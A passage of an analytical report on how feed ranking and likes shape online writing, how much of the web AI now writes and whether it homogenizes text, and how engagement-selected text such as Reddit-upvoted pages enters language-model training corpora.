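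Outside measurements don't settle the matter. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about politics rose 43 percent over 15 months, but that period began after clashes over Catalan separatism in fall 2017, before the new ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study of American parties' posts that found a shift in late 2018. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

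The 2018 evidence isolates the effect of ranking moderately well. The timing fits and the writers themselves say the ranking change was the cause, but there is no comparison group unaffected by the change.

### The same article in print and online

Newspapers often publish the same article under one headline in print and another online. Feed ranking can affect the online headline but should have little effect on the printed one, so the printed headline can serve as a comparison. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched the two versions for eleven large American newspapers and compared them before and after July 19, 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content.

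Shen scored each headline's political slant by checking whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with a 0.71-point larger gap between the headline and the newspaper's Facebook post. That figure fell by about 43 percent, to 0.41, in the three weeks after the announcement. Over four weeks, the drop was about 31 percent.

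Several checks suggest that newspapers were responding to Facebook and not to their readers. Average views per post fell by about 27 percent, which suggests that the feed was showing posts to fewer people. Engagement per view hardly changed, so the people who saw the posts seem to have had the same tastes as before. The newspapers didn't post less often, and Shen found no similar effect on randomly chosen dates when Facebook had announced nothing.

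However, the emotional tone of the posts did not move toward print, and online headlines remained more negative than print ones on average. Shen points out that the announcement concerned political content, so newspapers had no obvious reason to change their tone. Even so, the evidence that best isolates the effect of ranking shows an effect on political slant. The claim that ranking makes news more negative still depends on the 2018 complaints and the long-term trend in headlines, both of which have other possible explanations.

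The slant score is also crude. The online headline of one *New York Times* article described a Republican plan to "repeal the Affordable Care Act" and scored −7.17, well to the left. The print headline described a plan for "dismantling the Care Act" and scored exactly 0. Few readers would see such a large difference in slant. Such errors add noise and probably can't explain a sudden change in July 2022, but they make it hard to say how much the headlines' meaning changed.

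Shen also estimates that about 90 percent of the extra online slant would disappear if the algorithm stopped favoring it. That figure comes from a model of how readers, Facebook and newspapers make decisions, and is less reliable than the comparison of headlines before and after the announcement.

This study isolates ranking better than any of the other field studies, although it covers only a few weeks and only large newspapers. It matters for training data because, as Shen notes, a newspaper's Facebook posts and its website headlines are usually similar. Wording an editor chooses for the feed can therefore end up on a page that a crawler copies, even if the crawler never accesses Facebook.

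### How likes and shares teach outrage

Most people who post have no audience team and have to guess what a platform rewards. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes earlier research in which some creators believed that algorithms favor provocative content and changed theirs to match. Some thought that toxic comments might help them get seen. People can also learn from likes and shares without any theory about the algorithm.

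Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. They trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, along with blame or a wish to punish. They checked whether people who got more likes and shares for outrage on one day expressed more of it the next day they tweeted.

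Twitter users expressed slightly more outrage after their earlier outrage got more likes and shares. If that feedback doubled, say from 5 likes and shares to 10, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next time. The researchers adjusted for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week, and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

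A big news event could make people angry for several days and bring in likes at the same time, which would look as if the likes had taught them to express more outrage. The result held up when the researchers accounted for events on particular days. In two experiments with 240 people in total on a simulated version of Twitter, rewards for outrage again led to more of it. Negative language in general showed a weaker pattern, and none among the less politically engaged users.

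People learned from one another as well as from likes. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, users' posts depended less on the feedback they received. They could see what was normal by reading their feeds.

This is good evidence that feedback changes how people write, but much weaker evidence about ranking. A newest-first feed with a like button could have the same effect. Ranking probably strengthens the effect, since a promoted post reaches more people who can like it, but Brady and colleagues didn't compare feeds with and without ranking. Their study supports the conclusion that approval from other users encourages outrage. Senior author Molly Crockett goes further in the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, calling the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's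 business model."

### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

Writers can now use a language model to help them write for engagement. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied 995,629 public LinkedIn posts that 420,288 people published between June 2025 and February 2026. A detector gave each post an AI score from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it. The researchers then compared posts by the same person, using 559,149 posts by 106,968 people.

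For each 0.1 rise in AI score, a post received 1.5 percent more engagement, counted as reactions plus comments. That is about one extra reaction or comment on a typical post. Ten measurable features accounted for 92.4 percent of the association:

| Feature | Share of the association |
|---|---|
| Length | 59.9% |
| Links | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement | 4.8% |
| Formatting (bullets, emoji, hashtags) | −3.2% |
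| Sentiment | −3.1% |

The negative figures mean that the AI-assisted posts' formatting and sentiment were associated with less engagement. But those posts were longer, and a post twice as long as its writer's others got 24 percent more engagement. They also contained fewer links, and a post with a link got 17 percent less. With all ten features held constant, the AI score had almost no association with total engagement and a small one with comments. So there is little sign that readers preferred an AI style for its own sake.

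Posts that explicitly asked for comments, such as by offering a guide to readers who commented a particular word, received roughly 60 percent more comments. These requests are too rare to explain much of the overall pattern. Among authors with at least two posts, the fifth with the highest AI scores asked for comments in 3.4 percent of their posts, compared with 1.0 percent for the fifth with the lowest scores.

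Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 writers over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6 percent more engagement per post in the second half than in the first, and those whose scores fell by that much got 6.4 percent less. The first group also posted more often and wrote longer posts, so their total output grew by 22.8 percent. If that pattern is general, AI tools could increase the amount of engagement-optimized writing even if each post changed only a little.

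Comparing posts by the same author removes lasting differences between people, such as fame or profession, but not differences between one person's posts. A consultant might quickly post a link to an article, then use AI to polish a long announcement about a promotion. The announcement would probably get more reactions even without AI. The comparison over time has a similar problem, because someone who decides to take LinkedIn seriously may start using AI, post more often and look for new followers in the same month.

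The detector is another source of uncertainty. LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT scored 0.39 on average, compared with 0.50 for the recent ones, and 6.6 percent of the older posts fell into the highest category, for AI-generated text. The detector must therefore be partly measuring a style that people already used on LinkedIn. If longer or more polished human posts get higher scores, part of the association has nothing to do with AI.

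The study is weak evidence about ranking. It identifies a possible reward for using AI but doesn't show that authors adopted AI because of it. It also counts reactions and comments but not how many people saw each post. Posts with links may do badly because LinkedIn shows them to fewer people, or because readers follow the link and don't come back to react. Randomly assigning AI help to some of an author's drafts could show what the AI contributes. Researchers would also need view counts like the ones Shen had from Facebook to measure the effect of ranking.

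## How much of the web AI writes, and whether writing is becoming more alike

About a quarter of the pages that Common Crawl collects now contain AI-written text, according to the most careful estimate so far. Other estimates vary from a tenth to a half, mostly because they count different things. It is much less certain that this has made the web more uniform. In experiments, people who take ideas from a language model write stories that are more alike. The evidence from whole websites is weaker, and one researcher has withdrawn a finding of growing similarity after tracing it to the length of the texts.

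### Estimates from 10 to 50 percent

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, covers 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. Pew Research Center took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published sites, taken from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of web pages. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, covered only articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

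All four rely on detectors, programs that look for patterns more common in AI text than in human text. The company Pangram sells one and gives away a smaller version called Open Pangram.

| Study | What it counts | Date | Detector | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Common Crawl pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English; corrected for errors | 23.6% |
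| Same study | English-only pages among these | August 2026 | Same | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages in Common Crawl | July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% |
| Same study | Pages among these dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites | Mid-2025 | Pangram v3, uncorrected | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles in Common Crawl | January to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 49.9% |

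### Old pages and new ones

Estimates vary in large part because some count all pages and others count only new ones. A page unchanged since 2015 can't be AI-written, and the web has many such pages. Pew's two figures come from the same crawl, and the share more than triples when older pages are excluded.

The second figure is less reliable than the first. Only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in a crawl have a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset. As a rough check, if the detector flags 1 percent of older pages and 35 percent of newer ones, newer pages would have to make up about 26 percent of the crawl for it to flag 10 percent overall. If their real share is higher, the dated pages must overstate how much recent text AI writes.

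Graphite's sample is narrower still, because it includes only dated articles with code that identifies them as articles to search engines. Publishers who add that code usually want search traffic, so the sample probably leans toward commercial sites. This may be why Graphite gets the highest figure even though its definition is fairly strict. It counts an article only if most of the text appears to be AI-generated or AI-assisted, while Pew counts any page with significant signs of AI editing.

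Dolezal and colleagues sampled one page per site, which gives a site with ten pages as much weight as one with ten million. This probably raises their figure too, because AI text is more common on obscure sites.

The studies also report different trends, but both can be true because one tracks new articles and the other tracks all pages. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and about half by early 2025, then stayed there for five quarters. In *The uneven rise*, AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. If AI writes half of all new pages, and new pages replace a fifth of the archive each year, an archive that starts at 10 percent AI-written will be at 18 percent a year later. It would keep rising toward 50 percent, more and more slowly, even though AI's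 share of new pages stayed the same.

Graphite suspects that the AI-written share of new articles leveled off because AI articles do badly in search results. It's also possible that people now edit AI drafts more heavily and the detectors miss them. Graphite tested its detectors on articles written entirely by three recent models, and each detector missed fewer than 2 percent on average. It did not test them on AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

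People often write with AI and may use it for the outline, the first draft or the final polish, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out. Detectors differ in how many of these mixed texts they flag. Of 258 texts that people had written together with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94 percent and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, flagged 34 percent.

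### Correcting for a detector's errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts it catches, and its specificity is the share of human texts it correctly passes. If *p* is the true share of AI-written pages, the share it flags is:

flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

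Pew's detector flagged 10 percent of pages in July 2026. It also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake, which suggests a specificity of 99 percent. If its sensitivity is 80 percent, *p* is 0.09/0.79, or about 11.4 percent. Out of 10,000 pages, AI would have written 1,139. The detector would catch 911 of those and wrongly flag 89 of the 8,861 human pages, for a total of 1,000, which matches Pew's 10 percent.

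The result depends on both error rates. In tests on English text, Open Pangram's sensitivity ranged from 66 percent, which would put the true share at 13.8 percent, to 100 percent, which would put it at 9.1 percent. If sensitivity were still 80 percent but specificity were 95 percent instead of 99, the share would fall to 6.7 percent, because about half of the flagged pages would be human-written. Correcting Pew's figure for recently dated pages with 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity raises it from 35 to 43 percent, which is not far from Graphite's.

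So correction alone can't explain why Pew's figure for English pages is 10 percent and that of *The uneven rise* is 32.8 percent, a month apart, in the same archive and with the same main detector. The figures differ partly because *The uneven rise* dropped pages with little text and removed menus and other clutter before running the detector. Its researchers estimate that without these steps the detector would have flagged 13 to 19 percent of English pages. They say this range "brackets" Pew's 10 percent, but the whole range is higher. The two teams also used different cutoffs for flagging a page, and some of the gap remains unexplained.

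*The uneven rise* uses a more elaborate correction than the formula above. The researchers treated flags on pages collected before 2022 as errors and let the error rate vary with a page's language, length and type of site. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the early English-only pages but 28.5 percent of the early bilingual ones. To check that these were errors, the researchers ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 early pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

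The reported margin is 22.9 to 24.4 percent, but the real uncertainty is wider. No crawl since 2022 is known to be free of AI text, so a rise in flags could come from more AI writing or from more detector mistakes. The main analysis assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, around the start of 2022, and then stayed the same. Variations on that assumption gave 22.3 to 24.2 percent, and assuming no change gave 27.7 percent. In a pilot that let specificity (the share of human text correctly left unflagged) keep drifting, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9 and 22 percent. Such drift could occur if people had picked up chatbots' phrasing in their own writing, since detectors might then flag more and more human text.

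### Where the AI text is

AI text is most common on sites that other sites rarely link to. The researchers sorted domains by PageRank, which estimates how often someone who clicked links at random would land on each one. On the top 0.001 percent of domains, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI-written text in August 2026. On the bottom 90 percent, the figure was 27.5 percent. Those lower-ranked domains mostly belong to small businesses, local organizations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

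Other differences are just as large:

| Pages | Share AI-written, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Adjusting for language, length and type of domain barely changes the gap between central and obscure sites. The figure for pages without English is the least reliable, because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of AI text in a test on other languages. That figure ranges from 13.3 to 18.4 percent depending on the assumptions. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern by domain in 2026, when about one in ten .com pages were flagged for AI text, compared with one in a hundred .edu and .gov pages. Pew's figures are not corrected for detection errors.

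The least-linked 99 percent of domains hold about 70 percent of the pages and account for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. A page on a roofing contractor's site, for example, has probably never gone viral, and whoever had AI write it was more likely hoping it would appear in search results. Readers may therefore have played no part in selecting most of the AI text in Common Crawl. None of these four studies measures the posts that social media feeds select.

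### Whether web pages are becoming more alike

Researchers usually compare thousands of texts by turning each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The average over many pairs measures how alike the texts in a collection are.

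Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar new websites were to one another, using 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025. The sites their detector classed as AI-written had an average similarity of 0.0701, 33 percent higher than the 0.0526 for the rest. Both numbers are close to zero because two random web pages are rarely about the same thing. If 35 percent of sites are AI-written, and the similarity between an AI site and a human site is about 0.061, the average for all new sites would be 0.059, compared with 0.053 with no AI.

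The comparison also doesn't control for topic. People may use AI mostly for product descriptions and advice articles, which would resemble one another no matter who wrote them.

Dolezal and colleagues then checked whether six features of the web rose or fell with AI's share from month to month. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the feature and AI's share were unrelated. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

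| Monthly measure | Correlation with AI's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Similarity in style | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Repetitiveness | −0.02 | 0.89 |

New websites became more alike in meaning and more cheerful as AI text spread, with no significant change in the other four measures. But AI's share rose throughout those three years, so it would correlate with anything else that rose over the same period.

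The p-values make this worse, because they treat the months as independent. When a series changes slowly, each month mostly repeats the one before, and 33 months contain much less information than 33 separate observations. A common approximation for the number of independent months is:

n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here *n* is the number of months, and *a* and *b* are the correlations of each series with its own value a month earlier. If we guess that *a* is 0.95 for AI's share, which rose steadily, and *b* is 0.5 for similarity, the 33 months carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. The p-value for similarity in meaning then rises from 0.004 to about 0.13, and the one for positive tone rises to about 0.06. If each month's similarity were independent of the previous month's, no correction would be needed. Comparing monthly changes instead of levels would have been a better test,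 but Dolezal and colleagues report only levels.

The null results are no stronger. To check for factual errors, 50 people each reviewed claims from five articles. That covers at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, so a sizable increase in errors could go unnoticed. The style measure counts how many three-character sequences two texts share, which depends on their subject as well as their style. The test therefore doesn't disprove the view that individual writing styles are disappearing, which 83 percent of US adults in the team's survey leaned toward.

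Some habits of style have spread. Pew Research Center found that, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and use of "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Use of words from a list of those that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. Almost all of the increase in those words had happened by early 2024, while the sharp rise in em dashes came later. The signs of AI writing seem to change as the models do, and we can't tell from a few habits whether writing as a whole has become less varied.

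### A false alarm on Reddit

Similarity scores can also reflect things other than content, such as length. Fengming Liu had reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT arrived, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalyzed the same six million comments and found that the scores had mostly reflected comment length.

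They took 20,000 long comments and cut each one to different lengths. The average similarity was 0.904 when they kept only the first 10 words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. That difference is eight times the size of the effect Liu had originally reported, even though the comments were the same. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022. Because shorter comments score as less similar, the measure showed a trend toward variety while the comments were shrinking and a sudden shift toward sameness when they stopped.

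As a further check, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The scrambled data still reproduced 81 percent of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals. Liu withdrew the original finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the same error occurred in the opposite direction. Answers on two large technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and the measure counted the added length as homogenization. After Liu and Shu accounted for length, they found no homogenization on the technical sites.

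Text length could also skew the comparison between AI-written and other websites, since AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. It's hard to say by how much, because the effect of length depends on the program that computes the embeddings. Length made hardly any difference with one of the three programs that Liu and Shu tested on Reddit.

### How alike the models' answers are

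Text written with different chatbots could become more alike if the chatbots give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

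In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure how alike people's answers to the same requests would be, so these scores are hard to interpret. They compared the scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, and such responses naturally differ a lot. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of responses that answer the same request but express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so some of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

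Not all of it does, though. The original study's pairs passed a similarity score of 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses used a river. In a set of the original team's responses, 90.2 percent used a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving, so the responses in both sets clustered around one metaphor rather than two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

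Many people would also choose a river as a metaphor for time, because it is an obvious one. We can't tell how much less varied the models' answers are than people's until someone gives the same requests to a large group of people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) calls homogenization "a structural property of current LLMs", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

### People writing with AI

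Experiments on people come closer to showing whether AI makes writing more alike, because they include a group without AI. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser randomly chose which people would receive an idea from a language model, then compared the two groups' short stories. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the AI ideas made individual stories better but more like one another.

Doshi and Hauser had found that similarity rose by 0.56 standard deviations among writers who saw one AI idea, a medium-sized effect. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the 293 stories with three other embedding programs and found increases of 0.29 to 0.50. The AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer, so length could have caused some of the increase. When Liu and Shu controlled for length using the program that had produced the false alarm on Reddit, an effect of 0.21 remained, just short of statistical significance.

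One common adjustment reversed the result, making the AI-assisted stories look more varied. It subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding, then rescales the remainder to a standard size. Because AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, rescaling magnified the small remaining differences between them. Liu and Shu treat the reversal as a flaw in the adjustment, since the original effect reappeared under a measure that doesn't rescale.

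*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes two other experiments with similar results. In one, by Padmakumar and He, people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced a less diverse set of essays. In the other, by Anderson and colleagues, people who used a model to come up with ideas had more similar ideas as a group, even though each person felt more productive.

It's less clear whether AI narrows what people write about or only how they write it. According to the same review, Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. On the web, Dolezal and colleagues found more similarity in meaning but no significant change in style. Both results may be right, because someone who asks a model to polish a finished text has already decided what it says, unlike someone who asks for a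 whole article.

The experiments show that AI can make a group's writing more alike, but not how much this happens on the web, where people use many models, give them their own instructions, and often rewrite the result. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that several specialized assistants would expose writers to a wider range of ideas than a single general one.

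### AI or the same incentives

Writing can also become more alike because writers want the same reward. If a platform favors long posts without links, thousands of people may adopt that format without any help from AI. AI and platform rewards can also reinforce each other. AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn tend to get slightly more engagement, and writers who notice this may keep using whatever style the model gives them.

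Dolezal and colleagues write that economic incentives appear to drive the spread of AI text and the sameness that comes with it, but they don't test this. The writing experiments isolate the effect of AI because they assigned AI help at random. Shen's study of newspaper headlines isolates the effect of a ranking change made before ChatGPT existed, but it measured political slant, not variety. None of these studies separates sameness caused by AI from sameness caused by ranking.

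An experiment could do it by assigning writers at random to four groups, with or without AI and with either a flat fee or payment by the click. Suppose the average similarity within each group came out like this:

| | Flat fee | Paid by the click |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| With AI | 0.24 | 0.35 |

AI alone would add 0.04 and clicks alone 0.05, but the two together would add 0.15. The extra 0.06 would come from the combination, perhaps because writers used AI to copy whatever was getting clicks. An experiment that varied only one of the two could not measure this extra effect.

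Some writing was already becoming more alike before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so ChatGPT can't have caused that earlier change. News headlines had been taking on the features of clickbait for two decades. In the two Reddit forums that Liu and Shu studied, comments from the left and the right became much more alike between 2019 and 2022, then stopped converging before ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu don't know why. They also found that comments became more alike around major political events, because everyone was discussing the same news, and were back to normal by the sixth week. Anyone comparing the web before and after ChatGPT has to account for all of these changes before blaming either AI or the feeds.

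## How engagement-shaped text enters training corpora

Engagement-shaped text can reach a training corpus in three ways. A crawler can copy it from a public page, a developer can select it because people voted for it, or a platform can supply it from its own servers. Common Crawl documents its part in detail, including the formula it uses to rank sites. Platforms and the AI companies they supply disclose much less. Website owners also affect what crawlers collect, because they can refuse them, and reputable news sites do so far more often than sites known for misinformation.

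### How links steer the crawl

Common Crawl's database held 25 billion page addresses in August 2023, but a monthly crawl covers only two to three billion. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on staff interviews to explain how the crawler chooses which pages to fetch. A page's starting priority is its domain's harmonic centrality score, and the crawler raises the priority of pages it has never fetched or hasn't fetched for a while. Domains with high scores get more pages into the crawl, but even for Wikipedia the crawler fetches only a sample.

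Common Crawl (2026) says its crawler revisits pages that rarely change less and less often, which leaves more room for new and frequently updated pages. A site that publishes fifty short articles a day therefore gives the crawler more to collect than a site that publishes one careful article a month. Common Crawl gives no figure for how much this skews the archive.

Link ranking favors the big platforms. In Common Crawl's *IPv6 Adoption Across the Top 100,000 Web Hosts* (2026), Facebook ranks first, YouTube fifth, Instagram sixth, Twitter seventh, TikTok 31st and Reddit 58th. A Google server that delivers fonts ranks second. According to Common Crawl, the ranking counts links that load fonts, scripts and images as well as links people click. A host can therefore reach the top because web designers put its button or font on millions of pages, whether or not anybody reads the host's own pages.

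The platforms have few pages in the archive despite their high rank. Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and TikTok are all missing from Common Crawl's list of the 500 domains with the most pages in its December 2025 crawl. The smallest domains on the list had about 78,000 pages each, less than 0.004 percent of the crawl, so each platform had fewer. The blog host Blogspot had 19.4 million. According to Baack, Facebook has long refused the crawler. The crawler also limits the load it puts on any one site, which lowers the page counts of large domains.

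Engagement can still help a smaller site if it leads to links. Suppose a local news site is five links away from 300,000 other domains, and one of its stories spreads until a national newspaper links to it. If that puts the site three links away from those domains, its score rises by 300,000 × (1/3 − 1/5), or 40,000. A spammer who linked to the site from 1,000 new domains would add only 1,000. That helps explain why Common Crawl considers its measure harder to manipulate than PageRank. By raising the site's score, one widely shared story can also improve the chances of everything else on the site.

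In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, Burns (2026) presents a guide that Common Crawl wrote for marketers and warns, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." On the AI SEO & Business Automation Podcast, Burns said that Common Crawl's crawler would visit a site much more often if the site gained links from the core of the web. The warning is too strong, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers. But the advice gives site owners a reason to pursue links beyond improving their search rankings.

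A site's position in the web's network of links also affects what a model learns from it. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained small models on equal amounts of text from central sites, from peripheral sites, or from both. They defined central sites as those that most often lay on the shortest path between two others. Training on an even mix gave an average score of 41.4 percent on 23 tests, compared with 39.8 percent for text sampled uniformly. Central sites helped with symbolic reasoning, while peripheral ones helped with factual knowledge and common sense. Selecting pages by a measure close to PageRank brought no improvement. These differences are modest, and the tests measured knowledge and reasoning but not tone.

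Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that a filter can't recover a page the crawler never fetched. It's hard to say how far any of this applies to commercial models. Baack notes that leading companies increasingly keep their pretraining data secret, so outsiders can't tell which crawls they use or how they combine them with crawls of their own.

### Text that travels with a page

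Posts from closed platforms also enter the archive through other sites' pages. When a news site embeds a tweet in the standard way, the tweet's text becomes part of the article's code, and a crawler copies it with the rest of the page. Journalists tend to quote posts that have already attracted attention, so engagement has probably helped determine which posts enter this way.

Reader comments can arrive the same way if the site sends them as part of the page. If a script loads them afterwards, Common Crawl misses them, because its crawler doesn't run scripts. Developers then use software to extract each page's main text, and they filter out most pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that text third parties add to a page can still survive this curation.

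Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, provide a rough idea of how much text comes from sites with a reason to seek engagement. They studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora that developers filtered from Common Crawl. Annotators labeled a sample of the sites behind each corpus, and the researchers estimated how many of the tokens came from each type:

| Type of site | C4 | RefinedWeb | Dolma |
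|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly hosts users' own content | 28% | 40% | 37% |
| Shows automatic ads | 24% | 45% | 35% |
| Blogs | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| News and periodicals | 12% | 17% | 23% |
| Social media and forums | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The categories overlap, and the margins of error are wide, up to 34 points either way for RefinedWeb. None of the rows directly measures engagement-optimized writing. Sites that show ads usually earn more when more people visit, which gives their writers a motive to attract clicks, but many recipe sites with ads are written plainly. Sites with this motive probably supply a substantial part of these corpora, and social platforms probably supply much less directly.

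### Upvotes in corpus building

Developers have also used people's reactions to choose training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on a corpus called WebText. It contained about eight million web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI took the score as a hint that people had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny."

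Three karma is a low threshold, since a Reddit post starts with one point from its own author and needed only two more upvotes. A page with 3 points counted as much as one with 30,000, so the rule worked more as a check that somebody had thought the page worth reading than as a popularity ranking. It still gave the corpus Reddit's range of interests, because a page that no Reddit user had posted couldn't get in.

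The rule had more influence on the next model, GPT-3. A larger version of WebText supplied about 4 percent of the tokens OpenAI collected but 22 percent of those used in training, because OpenAI repeated that text more often. OpenAI also trained a classifier to recognize pages like the ones in WebText and other selected sources, and used it to filter Common Crawl, which made up roughly 60 percent of the training mix. Baack reports that EleutherAI, a research group, collected pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, then used them as the standard of quality when it filtered Common Crawl for its corpus, the Pile.

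The Allen Institute for AI included Reddit comments in its Dolma corpus but dropped those with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores tend to go with emotionally charged exchanges. By that reasoning, a minimum score would remove some of the quarrels that engagement ranking promotes.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering web text, trained a classifier partly on Reddit answers that users had rated highly. These answers came from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and made up half of the examples of good text. The other half came from a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers. The project trained the classifier to distinguish these examples from random web pages. It then used the classifier to score the pages in a huge crawl by how closely they resembled the good examples, and kept about the top tenth.

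Several open projects from 2025 and 2026 still use votes in this inherited form:

- *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a small model whose developers settled on 40 percent DataComp-LM text for the English web portion of their data. The other 60 percent came from FineWeb-Edu, which relies on a language model's ratings of educational value instead of votes.
- *Apertus* (2025), about a Swiss open model, also lists a version of DataComp-LM's corpus among its sources.
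- Badoni and colleagues got their best average score, 43.8 percent, when they combined link position with the DataComp-LM classifier's ratings.

Reddit users voted on answers, one project trained a classifier on the answers they liked, and later developers reused the classifier or the pages it had picked without having to look at the votes. In this way, a preference from a single forum can spread through a lot of training data without anyone choosing it again.

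### What an upvote measures

Upvotes mean different things on different forums. Suppose someone asks on a town's online forum when the last bus leaves. A reply that gives the time and links to the timetable gets 12 upvotes, while a joke reply, "when the driver gives up," gets 400. On Explain Like I'm Five, moderators would remove the joke because direct replies have to explain something, and the useful answer would rank first.

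Votes are most informative when readers can test an answer. On a programming site, for example, some of the people who upvote a fix have just tried it. Votes also draw on the judgment of many people, while a developer who writes a definition of quality relies on a few. SmolLM2's developers trained models on DataComp-LM's text, which was chosen partly on the basis of votes, and found that they did better on two tests of everyday common sense than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, which did better on tests of academic knowledge. The developers attribute DataComp-LM's advantage on the common sense tests to its more conversational and varied style.

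The objection is that voters aren't a good sample of readers. Baack points out that Reddit's users are fairly alike and that some belong to toxic communities, whose favorite links probably got into corpora of this kind. A rule that requires only three points treats points from a forum for cruel jokes the same as points from one for chemistry students. Votes also depend on how many people saw a post, which depends partly on how the feed ranked it based on earlier votes.

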